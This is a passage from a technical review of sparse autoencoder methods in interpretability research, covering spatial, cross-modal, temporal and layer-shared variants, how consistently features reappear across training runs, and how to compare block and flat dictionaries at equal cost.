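| One latent on 4 patches in each of four regions | 8 | 64 |
| Four latents, each on 4 patches of its own region | 8 | 16 |

The first two rows show that only the group penalty favors a shared latent within a region. The last two show a drawback of the exclusivity penalty. If one concept appears in four regions, this penalty is a quarter as large when each region has its own latent as when all four share one, so it can encourage feature splitting. The researchers report that S²AE distinguished individual people in a scene where the ordinary SAE had a latent for people in general. They consider this an improvement, but it could also be an example of feature splitting.

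Small details are at a disadvantage too. The group penalty pushes a latent towards zero on a given patch with a strength proportional to $1/\sqrt{m_{jg}}$, so the push is four times as strong for a latent active on one patch as it is on each patch for a latent active on 16. This removes stray activations, but it could also remove a latent for a small object inside a large region.

The baseline TopK SAE used 256 active latents per patch or token, while S²AE used 180 to 215. Both explained more than 99% of the variance. The main measure was the overlap between the patches where a latent fires and its best-matching region (the area they share divided by the area they cover together). At layer 15, overlap was 0.516 for the TopK SAE and 0.594 for S²AE, and the average gain over four layers was about 0.06.

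However, these regions came from the same clustering that the penalties used in training, so over-smoothing can improve the overlap score. For example, if the clustering puts the edge of a hat in the background region, the score goes up when the hat latent stops firing on that edge. Object outlines drawn by people would give an independent check, but the researchers did not compare their latents with any.

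The two penalties have opposite effects on how far the patches within a region activate the same latents. This agreement was 0.199 for the ordinary SAE, 0.211 with the group penalty alone, 0.080 with the exclusive penalty alone and 0.153 with both. Patches in the same region therefore share fewer latents under S²AE, which combines the penalties, than under the ordinary SAE. One possible reason is that the exclusive penalty most strongly suppresses latents that fire across the whole image, and those contribute to agreement in every region.

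S²AE's effect on meaning depends on which latents one counts. The researchers had language models summarise the image patches and the text that activate each latent, then judge whether the two summaries were consistent. Among latents that respond to both images and text, the consistent share rose at every layer. But fewer latents responded to both. Multiplying the two shares gives the proportion of all interpretable latents with a consistent meaning across images and text:

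| Layer | Respond to both | Consistent, among those | Consistent, among all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% → 72% | 29% → 34% | 23% → 24% |
| 10 | 77% → 48% | 33% → 37% | 25% → 18% |
| 15 | 68% → 40% | 32% → 35% | 22% → 14% |
| 20 | 66% → 55% | 31% → 32% | 20% → 18% |

A second score uses a separate vision-language model to measure how similar the image patches that activate a latent are to each other. It improved at all four layers for latents that respond to both images and text, but fell at layers 10, 15 and 20 for latents that respond only to images. Averaged over both kinds, it rose from 0.51 to 0.54 at layer 5 and fell slightly at the other three layers.

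The researchers also chose each latent's example images partly by how well its active patches overlapped with a region. This filters out images in which the latent fires across several regions, so the summaries contain little information about how latents behave at region boundaries.

*Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for over-smoothing. It adapts the two penalties to Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma 4 E2B, as part of a method for tracing a model's answers back to its training examples. The adapted penalties are divided by the size of each region so that large regions do not dominate. The paper compares a flat SAE with one that had only the spatial penalties, using photographs taken by blind people. With the penalties, the share of patches on which a latent fires fell from 31% to 12%. But semantic coherence scores also fell, from 0.0139 to 0.0049,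 as did scores for how well a latent's image regions match its text, from 0.048 to 0.012. The latents became more compact but less meaningful, which shows, as the smooth maps on DINOv3 did, that a tidy map may not be accurate.

Yao and colleagues then added a loss that matches each phrase of a caption to an image region. It treats the region where the model's attention to the phrase is strongest as the correct match, and the other regions in the image as incorrect ones. With both this loss and the spatial penalties, coherence rose to 0.0214 and the match with text to 0.084, higher than in the flat SAE, and the latents covered only 8% of patches. The spatial penalties therefore seem to need some other signal about meaning. These scores do not show whether latents stop at the right edges.

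### Images and their captions

In both of these experiments, the spatial penalties alone reduced the number of latents that are used equally for images and text. Flat SAEs already have this problem when trained on models such as CLIP, which encodes each image or caption as a single vector and places matching pairs close together. Many latents fire only for images or only for text, even though the vectors are aligned. Kaushik, Barch and Fanelli (2026) call this a *split dictionary* in *Decomposing Multimodal Embedding Spaces with Group-Sparse Autoencoders*.

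They prove that alignment does not force the split. Suppose that a picture of a dog activates atom $w_1$ and its caption activates atom $w_2$, and that the two atoms have a cosine similarity of 0.6. One can write

$$w_2 = 0.6\,w_1 + 0.8\,\tilde{w}$$

where $\tilde{w}$ is a new atom perpendicular to $w_1$. The caption can now use $w_1$ and $\tilde{w}$ instead of $w_2$, and it shares $w_1$ with the picture. The proof shows that every aligned pair has atoms with enough overlap for this step, provided that the coefficients are nonnegative. The new dictionary needs one more active atom per code, though, and up to one new atom for every pair in the data. The theorem therefore shows that a shared dictionary exists, but not that a compact or more interpretable one does.

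Their training method applies the group penalty to pairs. If $z$ is the code of an image and $w$ the code of its caption, the added term is

$$\lambda\sum_{i}\sqrt{z_i^2 + w_i^2}$$

Two coefficients of 1 contribute 1.41 if the image and caption use the same latent, and 2 if they use different ones. The second addition, masking, removes a random share of the latents (20% for CLIP) from both codes at each training step before TopK is applied, so the active latents for both come from the same remaining set. Masking also gives rarely used latents a chance to fire, but it might train some of them as substitutes for one another, which would make the dictionary more redundant.

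Under this penalty, a latent that fires with strength 1 on the image and not at all on the caption contributes 1, the same as under an L1 penalty, so disagreement between the two is not directly penalised. If the latent also fires on the caption with a coefficient of 0.2, the total rises only to 1.02, whereas a separate latent with that coefficient would add 0.2. A latent for a feature specific to images, such as camera blur, could therefore come to fire on loosely related text as well.

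For models including CLIP and the similar SigLIP 2, Kaushik and colleagues counted the latents that fired at least once on 10,000 new pairs.

| Model and method | Image only | Text only | Both | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP 2, TopK SAE | 1,590 | 2,234 | 3,206 | 5,258 |
| SigLIP 2, penalty and masking | 1,346 | 2,095 | 6,972 | 1,875 |
| CLIP, TopK SAE | 2,118 | 652 | 5,364 | 58 |
| CLIP, penalty and masking | 603 | 635 | 6,909 | 45 |

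The CLIP rows come from dictionaries trained on the COCO collection of captioned photographs. On SigLIP 2, most of the additional shared latents replaced dead ones, and the number of single-modality latents hardly changed. On CLIP, almost all of them replaced image-only latents, whose number fell by more than 70%. Some of the lost image-only latents may have been redundant copies of text latents, and others may have represented visual details that captions leave out. The counts do not distinguish these cases, and Kaushik and colleagues did not test whether features that are truly specific to one modality survive.

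One test checked whether shared latents keep enough information to match images with text. It compared the code of an image with the codes of the possible class names and picked the closest. An equivalent test for music used CLAP, a model that aligns audio and text.

| Test | TopK SAE | Group penalty | Penalty and masking | Original vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 image classes) | 65.7% | 80.8% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
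| ImageNet (1,000 image classes) | 30.3% | 35.4% | 37.3% | 68.6% |
| Music genres | 37.6% | 70.5% | 67.2% | 71.0% |
| Instruments | 26.5% | 30.3% | 35.4% | 33.9% |

If the penalty had merged the classes, accuracy should have fallen, so this is some evidence against severe over-smoothing. The ImageNet result shows that the codes still lose many fine distinctions, though fewer than the flat codes do. On SigLIP 2, where the flat SAE was already much better at this test, the gains were at most a few points, and masking slightly lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10. All of these tasks depend on content that images or sounds share with words, so they can't reveal the loss of a feature found in only one modality.

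Kaushik and colleagues also used the dictionaries to explain a classifier for blonde hair. The main latents from their method had names such as "blond girl" and "bleach", while those from the flat SAE included "cactus" and "polar bear". Each name is the word or phrase whose CLIP vector is closest to the latent's atom. An image-only atom may have no close match among text vectors even if its meaning is clear, so the odd names partly reflect the naming method.

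### Adjacent tokens

Many SAE latents on language models respond to local details, such as the word "The" at the start of a sentence. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is partly because the training method ignores the order of the tokens. The subject of a text usually persists even as the grammar changes from word to word.

Their temporal SAE reserves the first 20% of its latents for high-level features. As in a Matryoshka SAE, these latents must also reconstruct the activation on their own. A *contrastive loss* acts only on the high-level part. Training draws $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens from different places in the data. If $z_t^{(i)}$ is the high-level code of the second token in pair $i$, and $s$ is cosine similarity, the loss includes

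$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(i)}\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp s\big(z_t^{(i)},\, z_{t-1}^{(j)}\big)}$$

and a matching term with the two tokens' roles exchanged. The loss is low when a token's code resembles its neighbour's code and differs from the codes in other pairs. The comparison with other pairs prevents the most extreme smoothing. With two pairs, giving every token the same code makes each of the two terms 0.69, while codes that match within a pair and have nothing in common across pairs bring each term down to 0.31.

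The loss pulls the codes of adjacent tokens together even when the content really changes between them, as when a new topic starts. Such pairs are rare in ordinary text, so they have little influence on the average loss, and training does little to make the codes represent the change well.

Bhalla and colleagues compared their temporal SAE with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs on Pythia-160m and Gemma-2-2b, using about 16,000 latents with an average of 20 active. On Gemma, the temporal and Matryoshka SAEs explained 75% of the variance and BatchTopK explained 76%, and all three had an AutoInterp score of 83%. On Pythia, the temporal SAE had an AutoInterp score of 81%, slightly lower than the others' 83% and 85%.

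The smoothness measure was each active latent's largest jump between adjacent tokens, relative to the change in the activation. On Gemma, this jump averaged 0.10 for the high-level latents, compared with 0.15 for the corresponding part of the Matryoshka SAE. The low-level latents were less smooth than their Matryoshka counterparts (0.15 against 0.12), and the averages over all latents were nearly equal. So the loss mostly separated steady features from changeable ones within the dictionary, and hardly made the dictionary smoother overall.

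Classifiers trained on small sets of latents tested what information the codes contain. For each token in a set of exam questions, the classifiers had to identify the subject, the question it came from, or its part of speech. The temporal SAE did better than the other two on the first two tasks and about as well on the third.

In one variation with stronger smoothing, Bhalla and colleagues paired each token with a random one from up to about 25 positions earlier, instead of with the previous token. On Pythia, with five latents per classifier, accuracy at identifying the question rose by 11 points, but accuracy fell by 10 points on parts of speech and 2 on the subject. Linking more distant tokens favored information about the whole passage over information about the word. In another variation, they replaced the contrastive loss with a penalty on the squared difference between adjacent codes.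 This lowered accuracy by 7 points on the subject and 10 on the question, and made the high-level latents less smooth. Shrinking the codes reduces the squared difference between them but does not change their cosine similarity.

Bhalla and colleagues also tested how latents respond to abrupt changes of topic. They joined a biology question, a letter by Charles Darwin, an encyclopedia article on *Animal Farm* and a mathematics question into one text, then plotted the eight most active latents. Different latents became active in different passages, with clear transitions between them. In a similar test that joined Newton's *Principia* in Latin, a genetics question and the Bhagavad Gita, the top latents of a Matryoshka SAE fluctuated from token to token and did not distinguish the passages.

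Some of the temporal latents kept firing in later, unrelated passages. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the language model retains earlier context, which the SAE then picks up. This is plausible because the encoder's only input is the current activation. But the contrastive loss also favors latents that follow retained context over latents that follow the current subject, so the training may have contributed. Comparing how many tokens old latents take to switch off in temporal and flat SAEs would help separate these explanations. The passages were also very different, so a gradual change of subject within one article would be a harder test.

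Persistent latents suit steering because they normally stay on across tokens, and steering usually adds a feature to every token of a passage. Across 30 features, steering with the high-level latents gave a better balance between adding the intended content and keeping the text coherent than steering with Matryoshka latents did.

### Similar layers

*Group-SAE* (Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues, 2024) saves computation by training one ordinary TopK SAE for each group of similar layers, where researchers usually train a separate SAE for every layer. "Group" refers only to the layers. The method does not use group sparsity, and it is unrelated to the Group SAEs with paired latents described earlier.

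To find similar layers, Ghilardi and colleagues measure the angle between the activations of the same token at two layers, averaged over 10 million tokens. They repeatedly merge the closest groups of layers, then choose the number of groups with

$$\mathrm{AMAD}(G) = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} D_g$$

where $D_g$ is the largest average angle between two layers in group $g$, as a fraction of 180 degrees. They use the smallest number of groups for which this is below 0.2, or 36 degrees. The last layer always keeps its own SAE. For Pythia-160M, the rule divides the other 11 layers into five pairs and one single layer. The single layer counts as zero, so the average angle within the pairs is slightly larger, about 39 degrees.

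Training adds no loss term. Each shared SAE is trained on a billion tokens, the same number as an SAE for one layer, and each activation comes from a random layer in its group. Sharing cut total computation by 43% for Pythia-160M and by about 53% for Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B. But the share of unexplained variance rose by about 0.015, and replacing activations with reconstructions raised the model's prediction error by about 0.6 percentage points more than it did with single-layer SAEs.

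With the same compute, shared SAEs did better than a smaller SAE for every layer. On Pythia-1B, they raised prediction error by 6.4%, compared with 8.1% for the smaller SAEs. The choice of groups made less difference. Dividing the layers into evenly sized groups raised error by 6.6% on Pythia-1B, and on Pythia-160M it raised error less than the similarity rule did (5.4% against 6.0%). In a sample of 64 random latents from each SAE, shared SAEs had automatic interpretability scores close to those of single-layer SAEs.

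Over-smoothing here would mean using one atom for a feature that a layer has changed. Suppose a feature's direction turns by 36 degrees between two layers. An atom halfway between the two directions is 18 degrees from each, so it loses about 10% of the feature's energy at each layer. The angle between whole activations is a poor measure of how often this happens, because two activations can be similar overall even if one small feature has turned sharply.

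Ghilardi and colleagues ran two checks relevant to this averaging. In the first, they matched each atom from a single-layer SAE with its most similar atom in each shared SAE. Mean similarity was highest for the shared SAE that had trained on that layer, as one would hope. But the averaged atom in the example above would have a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the correct atom at either layer, so a high score does not rule out averaging.

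The second check was to record the layers at which each shared latent fires. Latents often fired most at one layer and less at its neighbours, and those that peaked at the first or last layer of a group were more specific to that layer. The shared dictionaries therefore kept some differences between layers. These records do not show whether a latent that fires at two layers represents a feature that stays the same or a compromise between two directions.

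Later work has also linked layers without requiring them to share atoms. In the GPT-2 crosscoder described earlier, the encoder and decoder work on different layers, so a feature can have a different direction in each. Comparing the two directions could show which features' directions change between layers, and whether a shared SAE represents those features worse than the rest.

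## Do different training runs find the same features?

If a latent corresponds to something the network represents, SAEs trained from different random starts should all find it. Agreement doesn't prove that a feature is real, because two runs can make the same mistake, but a latent that appears in only one run is a weak basis for a claim about the network. For flat dictionaries, published estimates of the share of latents that reappear range from under 2% to 81%, partly because researchers define a match differently.

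### Matching two dictionaries

The numbering of atoms is arbitrary, so atom 5 in one run may correspond to atom 9,000 in another. Researchers compute the cosine similarity between every atom of one dictionary and every atom of the other, then decide which atoms to pair. Here is an example with two atoms in each dictionary:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| A2 | 0.85 | 0.10 |

Matching each A atom to its nearest neighbour pairs both with B1 and gives a mean similarity of 0.875, but leaves B2 unmatched. Pairing the two most similar atoms first leaves A2 with B2, and the mean falls to 0.50. The *Hungarian algorithm* finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Here it pairs A1 with B2 and A2 with B1, for a mean of 0.825.

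Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, use this pairing to define the pairwise dictionary mean correlation coefficient, or *PW-MCC*:

$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\max_{\pi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|\langle w_i,\, w'_{\pi(i)}\rangle|}{\lVert w_i\rVert_2\,\lVert w'_{\pi(i)}\rVert_2}$$

Here $w_i$ and $w'_j$ are the atoms of the two dictionaries, and $\pi$ ranges over all one-to-one pairings. A score of 1 means the dictionaries are identical apart from the order, length and sign of their atoms. Ignoring the sign is debatable for SAEs with non-negative coefficients, since two opposite atoms fire on different inputs. Two random dictionaries of 16,384 atoms in 768 dimensions would score roughly 0.15 rather than 0.

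### When the score reaches 0.80

Song and colleagues trained seven kinds of SAE on layer 8 of Pythia-160M, with 16,384 latents and 500 million tokens. TopK and BatchTopK were the most consistent, and TopK had a PW-MCC of about 0.80. This is close to a best case, because they chose the settings that gave each kind of SAE its highest PW-MCC. In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) inspected the code and found that the runs also saw the data in the same order.

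Common latents matched much more closely than rare ones. In the TopK SAE, the most frequent group of matched latents had an average similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.51 for the rarest group. Similar atoms also tended to get similar explanations. When a language model rated the similarity of the two explanations in each matched pair from 1 to 10, pairs with an atom similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and pairs below 0.11 averaged 1.7.

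There is some theoretical reason to expect different runs to find the same features. Song and colleagues adapt a theorem under which two dictionaries must be identical, apart from order and scale, if both exactly reconstruct a sufficiently rich set of activations using $k$ atoms per activation. Both must also satisfy the *spark condition*, which means that two different codes with at most $k$ active atoms never produce the same activation. In a synthetic test with 16 features in eight dimensions, three of them active at a time, TopK atoms had an average similarity of 0.97 with the true features, compared with 0.63 for an SAE with an L1 penalty. TopK reached this similarity with only 50,000 codes, whereas the theorem's sufficient set for this case has 940,800.

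The spark condition fails when a dictionary splits a concept manifold. If three atoms lie in the plane of a ring, the third is a combination of the other two, so an activation along the third atom can be coded with that atom alone or with the other two. The theorem then gives no guarantee for $k \geq 2$.

Spare latents can lower the PW-MCC between runs even when a dictionary finds the true features. With 80 true features and 160 latents, the best-matching latents had an average similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but PW-MCC was only 0.77. Several latents could represent the same feature equally well, and different runs learned different ones.

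PW-MCC can also make a feature look more consistent across runs when the dictionaries split it more finely. Suppose two runs each cover a ring with evenly spaced atoms, and the second run's atoms sit halfway between the first's. The runs have no atom in common, but their matched similarity is 0.71 with four atoms each, 0.92 with eight, and 0.98 with sixteen.

### Which latents reappear

A mean over the whole dictionary does not identify which latents one can rely on. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimate this for each latent separately. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, differing only in their random starts. For each latent $i$ in one run, they computed the share of the other $N = 95$ runs that contain a similar atom:

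$$\hat{p}_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\Big[\max_j \cos\big(w_i,\, w_j^{(k)}\big) \geq 0.7\Big]$$

A latent counts as *stable* if it reappears in at least 95% of runs and *unstable* if it reappears in at most 5%. With 64 active latents per token, 52% of latents were stable and 10% were unstable. Longer training helped only up to a point, and about 8% were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

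Gerasimov and colleagues tested how much each group contributes by removing a number of stable latents from the reconstructions and, separately, four times as many unstable ones. The larger number more than compensates for unstable latents firing less often (on 0.18% of tokens, compared with 0.44% for stable ones). Removing the stable latents still did much more damage to both reconstruction and next-token prediction. The unstable latents mostly responded to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic explanations, compared with 11% for stable latents.

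Checking whether latents reappear across training runs also reveals a failure that AutoInterp can miss. When the same researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing about language, few latents reappeared, but the SAEs could still get high AutoInterp scores.

The kind of SAE makes a large difference. These are results for GPT-2:

| SAE | Active latents | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
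|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 87.6% | 71.6% | 2.8% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |

The L1 version is the most stable in this comparison but reconstructs worst. An earlier study by Paulo and Belrose also found L1 more stable than TopK, and reported that SAEs on Llama 3 8B shared as few as 30% of their features. Song and colleagues, however, found TopK more consistent than L1. Brzozowski and Chung cite a suggestion that different numbers of dead latents explain part of this conflict. HierarchicalTopK trains one SAE to reconstruct well at several values of $k$. Worse reconstruction does not fully explain its gain in stability, because TopK SAEs with similar explained variance had only about 56% to 62% stable latents.

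### Unstable latents in a shared subspace

Individual unstable latents rarely reappear in other runs, but the region of activation space they occupy does. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the main directions of the unstable latents in one run also accounted well for the unstable latents in other runs. They suggest that runs often learn different bases for the same subspace.

However, that subspace is very large. Its effective rank was 59% to 65% of the activation space's dimensions, compared with about 80% for the stable atoms. Even a random direction would have around 60% of its energy inside a subspace of that size, so finding the same subspace again is much weaker evidence than finding the same plane again would be.

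A synthetic test shows more clearly how basis choice could cause instability. It used 100 features in 32 dimensions, 80 in unrelated directions and 20 in a single plane. Latents for the 80 features reappeared in nearly every run, while those for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The runs still recovered the plane itself better than chance, and a block dictionary could in principle represent it as a single block.

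In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) found that latents with many close neighbours tended to be more stable, the opposite of what they had expected. They measured *crowding* as an atom's average cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. In TopK SAEs on Pythia-70M, a randomly chosen stable latent was more crowded than a randomly chosen unstable one 82% of the time. Firing frequency separated the two groups only 61% of the time, and a classifier that combined six measurements from a single run reached 87%.

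A crowded atom could be more likely to count as stable simply because another run is likely to contain some atom near it. With a threshold of 0.7, four or more atoms evenly spaced around a ring would always count as stable, however far the second run had rotated them. Lim and colleagues checked for this by comparing when the matched latents fire. The typical correlation was 0.90 for matched pairs and at most 0.03 for the second-best match. Requiring a correlation of at least 0.5 hardly changed the classifier's accuracy. Most of the crowded latents therefore seem to be the same in different runs. This is compatible with the shared subspace, because atoms can occupy a subspace of several hundred dimensions without being close to one another.

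### Making flat dictionaries more consistent

Penalising large weights can make training runs agree on more features. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) adds the squared weights of the encoder and decoder to the loss. The decoder atoms are fixed at unit length, so the penalty affects only the encoder. A latent counts as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both match it to the same latent in another run, with both similarities above 0.7. On Pythia-70M, the penalty raised the shared fraction of live latents from under 2% to about 35%, and AutoInterp scores stayed much the same.

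But the penalty also killed about 90% of the latents. At 40 active latents per token, it left 1,699 of 16,384, and the number of shared latents rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the gain comes from the smaller dictionary, but they did not train a small one without the penalty to test this.

Their starting figure of under 2% is also far below the 64% of latents that Lim and colleagues found to be stable in the same layer of the same model, with 64 active latents. The stricter definition explains only part of the gap, because fewer than 10% passed a test on the decoder alone. Training length can also have a large effect. Among the latents that Lim and colleagues could classify as stable or unstable, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million tokens to 76% after a billion.

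The encoder may also cause inconsistency, since it computes each code in one pass and often misses the best one. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) replaces it with a separate optimisation for every activation. Across four settings with vision and language models, this raised the cross-seed consistency of atoms by 17.6% and of coefficients by 35.9%, relative to the average of six kinds of SAE. The gain over the best of the six would be smaller. Flat dictionaries can therefore become more consistent without any rule about which atoms fire together, although finding each code takes longer.

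### Atoms built from averages of data points

Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, restrict where the atoms can lie. They first reduce the training activations to 32,000 cluster centres $c_j$. Each atom is then a weighted average of the centres plus a small correction:

$$w_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,c_j + r_i, \qquad \alpha_{ij} \geq 0, \quad \sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1$$

where a limit on the length of $r_i$ keeps the atom close to the data. Training adjusts the weights $\alpha_{ij}$ and the corrections, while the centres stay fixed. On DINOv2, the average similarity of matched atoms was 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, and explained variance was almost the same (89.3% and 89.5%).

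Brzozowski and Chung dispute that the averaging caused this agreement. The runs all started their atoms at the same centres, so the dictionaries were identical before training. To test whether this shared starting point explained the agreement, Brzozowski and Chung also started an ordinary TopK SAE from the centres. In the table, distance is 1 minus the average similarity of matched atoms.

| Dictionary | DINOv2: distance | DINOv2: $R^2$ | Pythia-160M: distance | Pythia-160M: $R^2$ |
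|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, random start | 0.433 | 0.573 | 0.200 | 0.937 |
| Archetypal | 0.243 | 0.542 | 0.170 | 0.758 |
| TopK, started from the centres | 0.068 | 0.570 | 0.112 | 0.914 |

When both started from the same point, the ordinary SAE was more consistent than the archetypal one and reconstructed better. With random starts on Pythia-160M, the archetypal runs ended further apart, at a distance of about 0.35 compared with 0.17 for the ordinary ones. Starting every run from the same centres is a reasonable way to get a repeatable dictionary, but agreement between those runs doesn't show that the data determine the features. These tests covered only photographs of rabbits and one layer of a small language model, with no tuning of the settings, so the archetypal constraint may help elsewhere.

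Averaging could also make atoms less sharp. Suppose every activation contains a common offset $\mu$ and the activations in one cluster share a feature $f$. Averaging the cluster cancels the features that vary but leaves $f + \mu$. If $f$ and $\mu$ are perpendicular and equally long, the resulting atom has a cosine similarity of only 0.71 with $f$. A weighted average of cluster centres cannot remove the offset, because the weights add up to 1. Subtracting the mean activation before clustering removes it. A rare feature without its own cluster would still be mixed with neighbouring features.

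The evidence on sharpness is mixed and indirect. On DINOv2, the archetypal atoms were concentrated in far fewer directions than the TopK atoms, with a stable rank of 5.9 compared with 142. But a shared offset alone could produce this, since an average similarity of 0.17 between atoms is enough to hold the stable rank below 6. Brzozowski and Chung measured an average similarity of 0.30 between cluster centres on DINOv2 before subtracting the mean, and about zero afterwards. Such an offset also makes unrelated atoms look similar when researchers compare runs. In images that combined four objects, single archetypal latents identified the objects with 94% accuracy, compared with 81% for TopK. This is evidence against severe blur for whole objects, but averaging would be most likely to harm rare and fine-grained features.

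### Comparing blocks as subspaces

PW-MCC does not suit blocks, because the basis inside a block is arbitrary. A suitable score must depend only on the subspaces. Let the columns of the $d \times b$ matrices $D$ and $D'$ be orthonormal bases of two blocks. Their similarity is

$$s(D, D') = \frac{1}{b}\,\lVert D^\top D' \rVert_F^2$$

The entries of $D^\top D'$ are the cosines between the atoms of the two blocks, and the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of their squares. In the earlier example of one plane with two bases 45 degrees apart, all four squares are 0.5, so the score is $2/2 = 1$, whereas PW-MCC would be only 0.71. More generally, if the subspaces are equal, then $D' = DQ$ for some rotation or reflection $Q$, so $D^\top D' = Q$, and the squared entries of $Q$ add up to $b$.

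A random subspace scores $b/d$ on average, because a random $b$-dimensional subspace captows an average share $b/d$ of each unit vector's energy. For blocks of three in 768 dimensions, that is about 0.004. The best match among thousands of blocks will score higher by chance, so a fair baseline would come from matching whole dictionaries of random blocks. The Hungarian algorithm works as before, with $s$ in place of the cosine.

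The score is on a different scale from PW-MCC because, for single atoms, it equals the squared cosine. A cosine of 0.80 therefore gives a score of 0.64. If the atoms in a block are not orthonormal, as in SASA, computing the score first requires an orthonormal basis for the subspace they span.

Dimensions that a block hardly uses can lower the score. If two three-dimensional blocks both contain the plane of the months, but their third directions are perpendicular, the score is 2/3 even though both represent the months completely. For 16-dimensional blocks that share only three directions, it can be as low as 3/16. One remedy is to weight each direction by its use. If $m = Dz$ is the block's contribution to an activation, then

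$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D'^\top m\rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert m\rVert_2^2}$$

is the share of its energy that lies inside the other block. This is 1 for the two month blocks. It is also 1 if the other block contains the months and an unrelated concept, so one should compute it in both directions.

### What is known about blocks

A search found no study that compared block and flat dictionaries across seeds at an equal budget, though it may have missed one. The evidence that blocks are more consistent is therefore indirect: the synthetic result that latents confined to a plane are individually unstable, and Dalili and Mahdavi's proof that, for a single idealised feature, the best solution recovers the feature's subspace. They also averaged SASA's absorption scores over three seeds, but an average score doesn't show whether the runs learned the same blocks.

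The closest experiment is in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, which trained the Grassmannian design from ten random starts on the synthetic shapes described earlier. Each line segment, sphere, helix and torus had its own block that recovered it well in almost every run. Recovery of the other shapes was less reliable, and a shape that one block captured in one run could be split between two blocks in another. Still, every shape had a block to itself in at least one of the ten runs. The results were similar when some shapes tended to occur together. But the experiment included no flat SAE trained from several seeds, and real activations are probably less tidy than the synthetic data.

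A direct test could use the GPT-2 setting in which Dalili and Mahdavi compared SASA's 4,096 blocks of six with flat SAEs, training about ten of each from independent random starts. Some runs should also change the order of the data, since most existing studies keep it fixed, which probably makes runs easier to match.

A fair comparison would give flat dictionaries the same freedom to rotate that the subspace score gives blocks. One could group their atoms into sixes by how often they fire together, then compare the subspaces of these groups between runs. Random groups of six would provide a baseline. Blocks would also have an advantage because they are fewer and fire more often, so the comparison should match units by firing frequency and include a flat dictionary with only 4,096 atoms.

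Latents with similar directions need not have similar effects. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes also testing matched latents by how removing them changes the model's output. On DINOv2, the share of pairs that passed this test rose from layer 6 to layer 11. The same test would work for blocks.

If different runs mainly choose different bases for the same subspaces, the grouped flat atoms should match across runs almost as well as the blocks. If the blocks match and the groups don't, the block rule is making training more consistent. Blocks could also do worse, because two runs that divide a four-dimensional concept between blocks differently would match poorly even if the combined subspace were the same.

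## Measuring feature quality at equal cost

Reconstruction quality isn't enough to choose between block and flat dictionaries, because enlarging either kind in any way improves it. On DINOv3, Fel and colleagues found that explained variance ($R^2$) rose with the number of blocks, the number of active blocks and the block size. Their curves compare dictionaries with equal numbers of blocks and active blocks, so a dictionary with blocks of four has four times as many atoms and active coefficients as the corresponding SAE. Its advantage in $R^2$ was largest in small dictionaries and shrank in wide ones, where several small blocks can cover one factor.

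### Four ways to match the budget

SASA's main GPT-2 dictionary has 4,096 blocks of six atoms and activates 20 blocks per token. A flat dictionary can match it in four ways:

| Budget | SASA | Matching flat dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder columns | 24,576 | 24,576 atoms |
| Non-zero numbers | 120 | 120 active latents |
| Active units | 20 | 20 active latents |
| Bits | about 1,139 | about 67 active latents |

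The last row gives the number of bits for the list of active units and their coefficients, assuming each dictionary has 24,576 atoms. A signed coefficient takes 8 bits and a non-negative one takes 7.

The number of decoder columns determines how much memory a dictionary needs and much of its training compute. The number of non-zero coefficients limits how much information a code can pass to a classifier. The number of active units determines how many items a person has to look up to read a code, although a block takes longer to understand than a latent. Bits measure both the list of active units and the coefficients in the same unit.

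The choice of cost measure can change which dictionary scores best. Dalili and Mahdavi trained several GPT-2 dictionaries with 12,288 atoms each. The table lists their CE scores and adds bit counts calculated as above.

| Dictionary | Active units | Non-zero numbers | Bits | CE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 30 | 30 | 510 | 98.7% |
| TopK | 60 | 60 | 963 | 99.2% |
| SASA, width 4 | 30 | 120 | 1,200 | 98.8% |
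| TopK | 120 | 120 | 1,809 | 99.5% |
| SASA, width 8 | 30 | 240 | 2,129 | 99.3% |
| TopK | 240 | 240 | 3,380 | 99.8% |

With 30 active units, both SASA dictionaries score higher than TopK, but with equal non-zero numbers, TopK scores higher. TopK with 60 latents also scores higher than SASA with width 4 while using fewer bits. It still scores higher at 4 bits per signed coefficient and 3 per non-negative one, where the two need almost the same number of bits (723 and 720). Family absorption mostly shifts the other way. SASA leads at equal non-zero numbers, but this lead largely disappears at equal active units.

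### Description length, term by term

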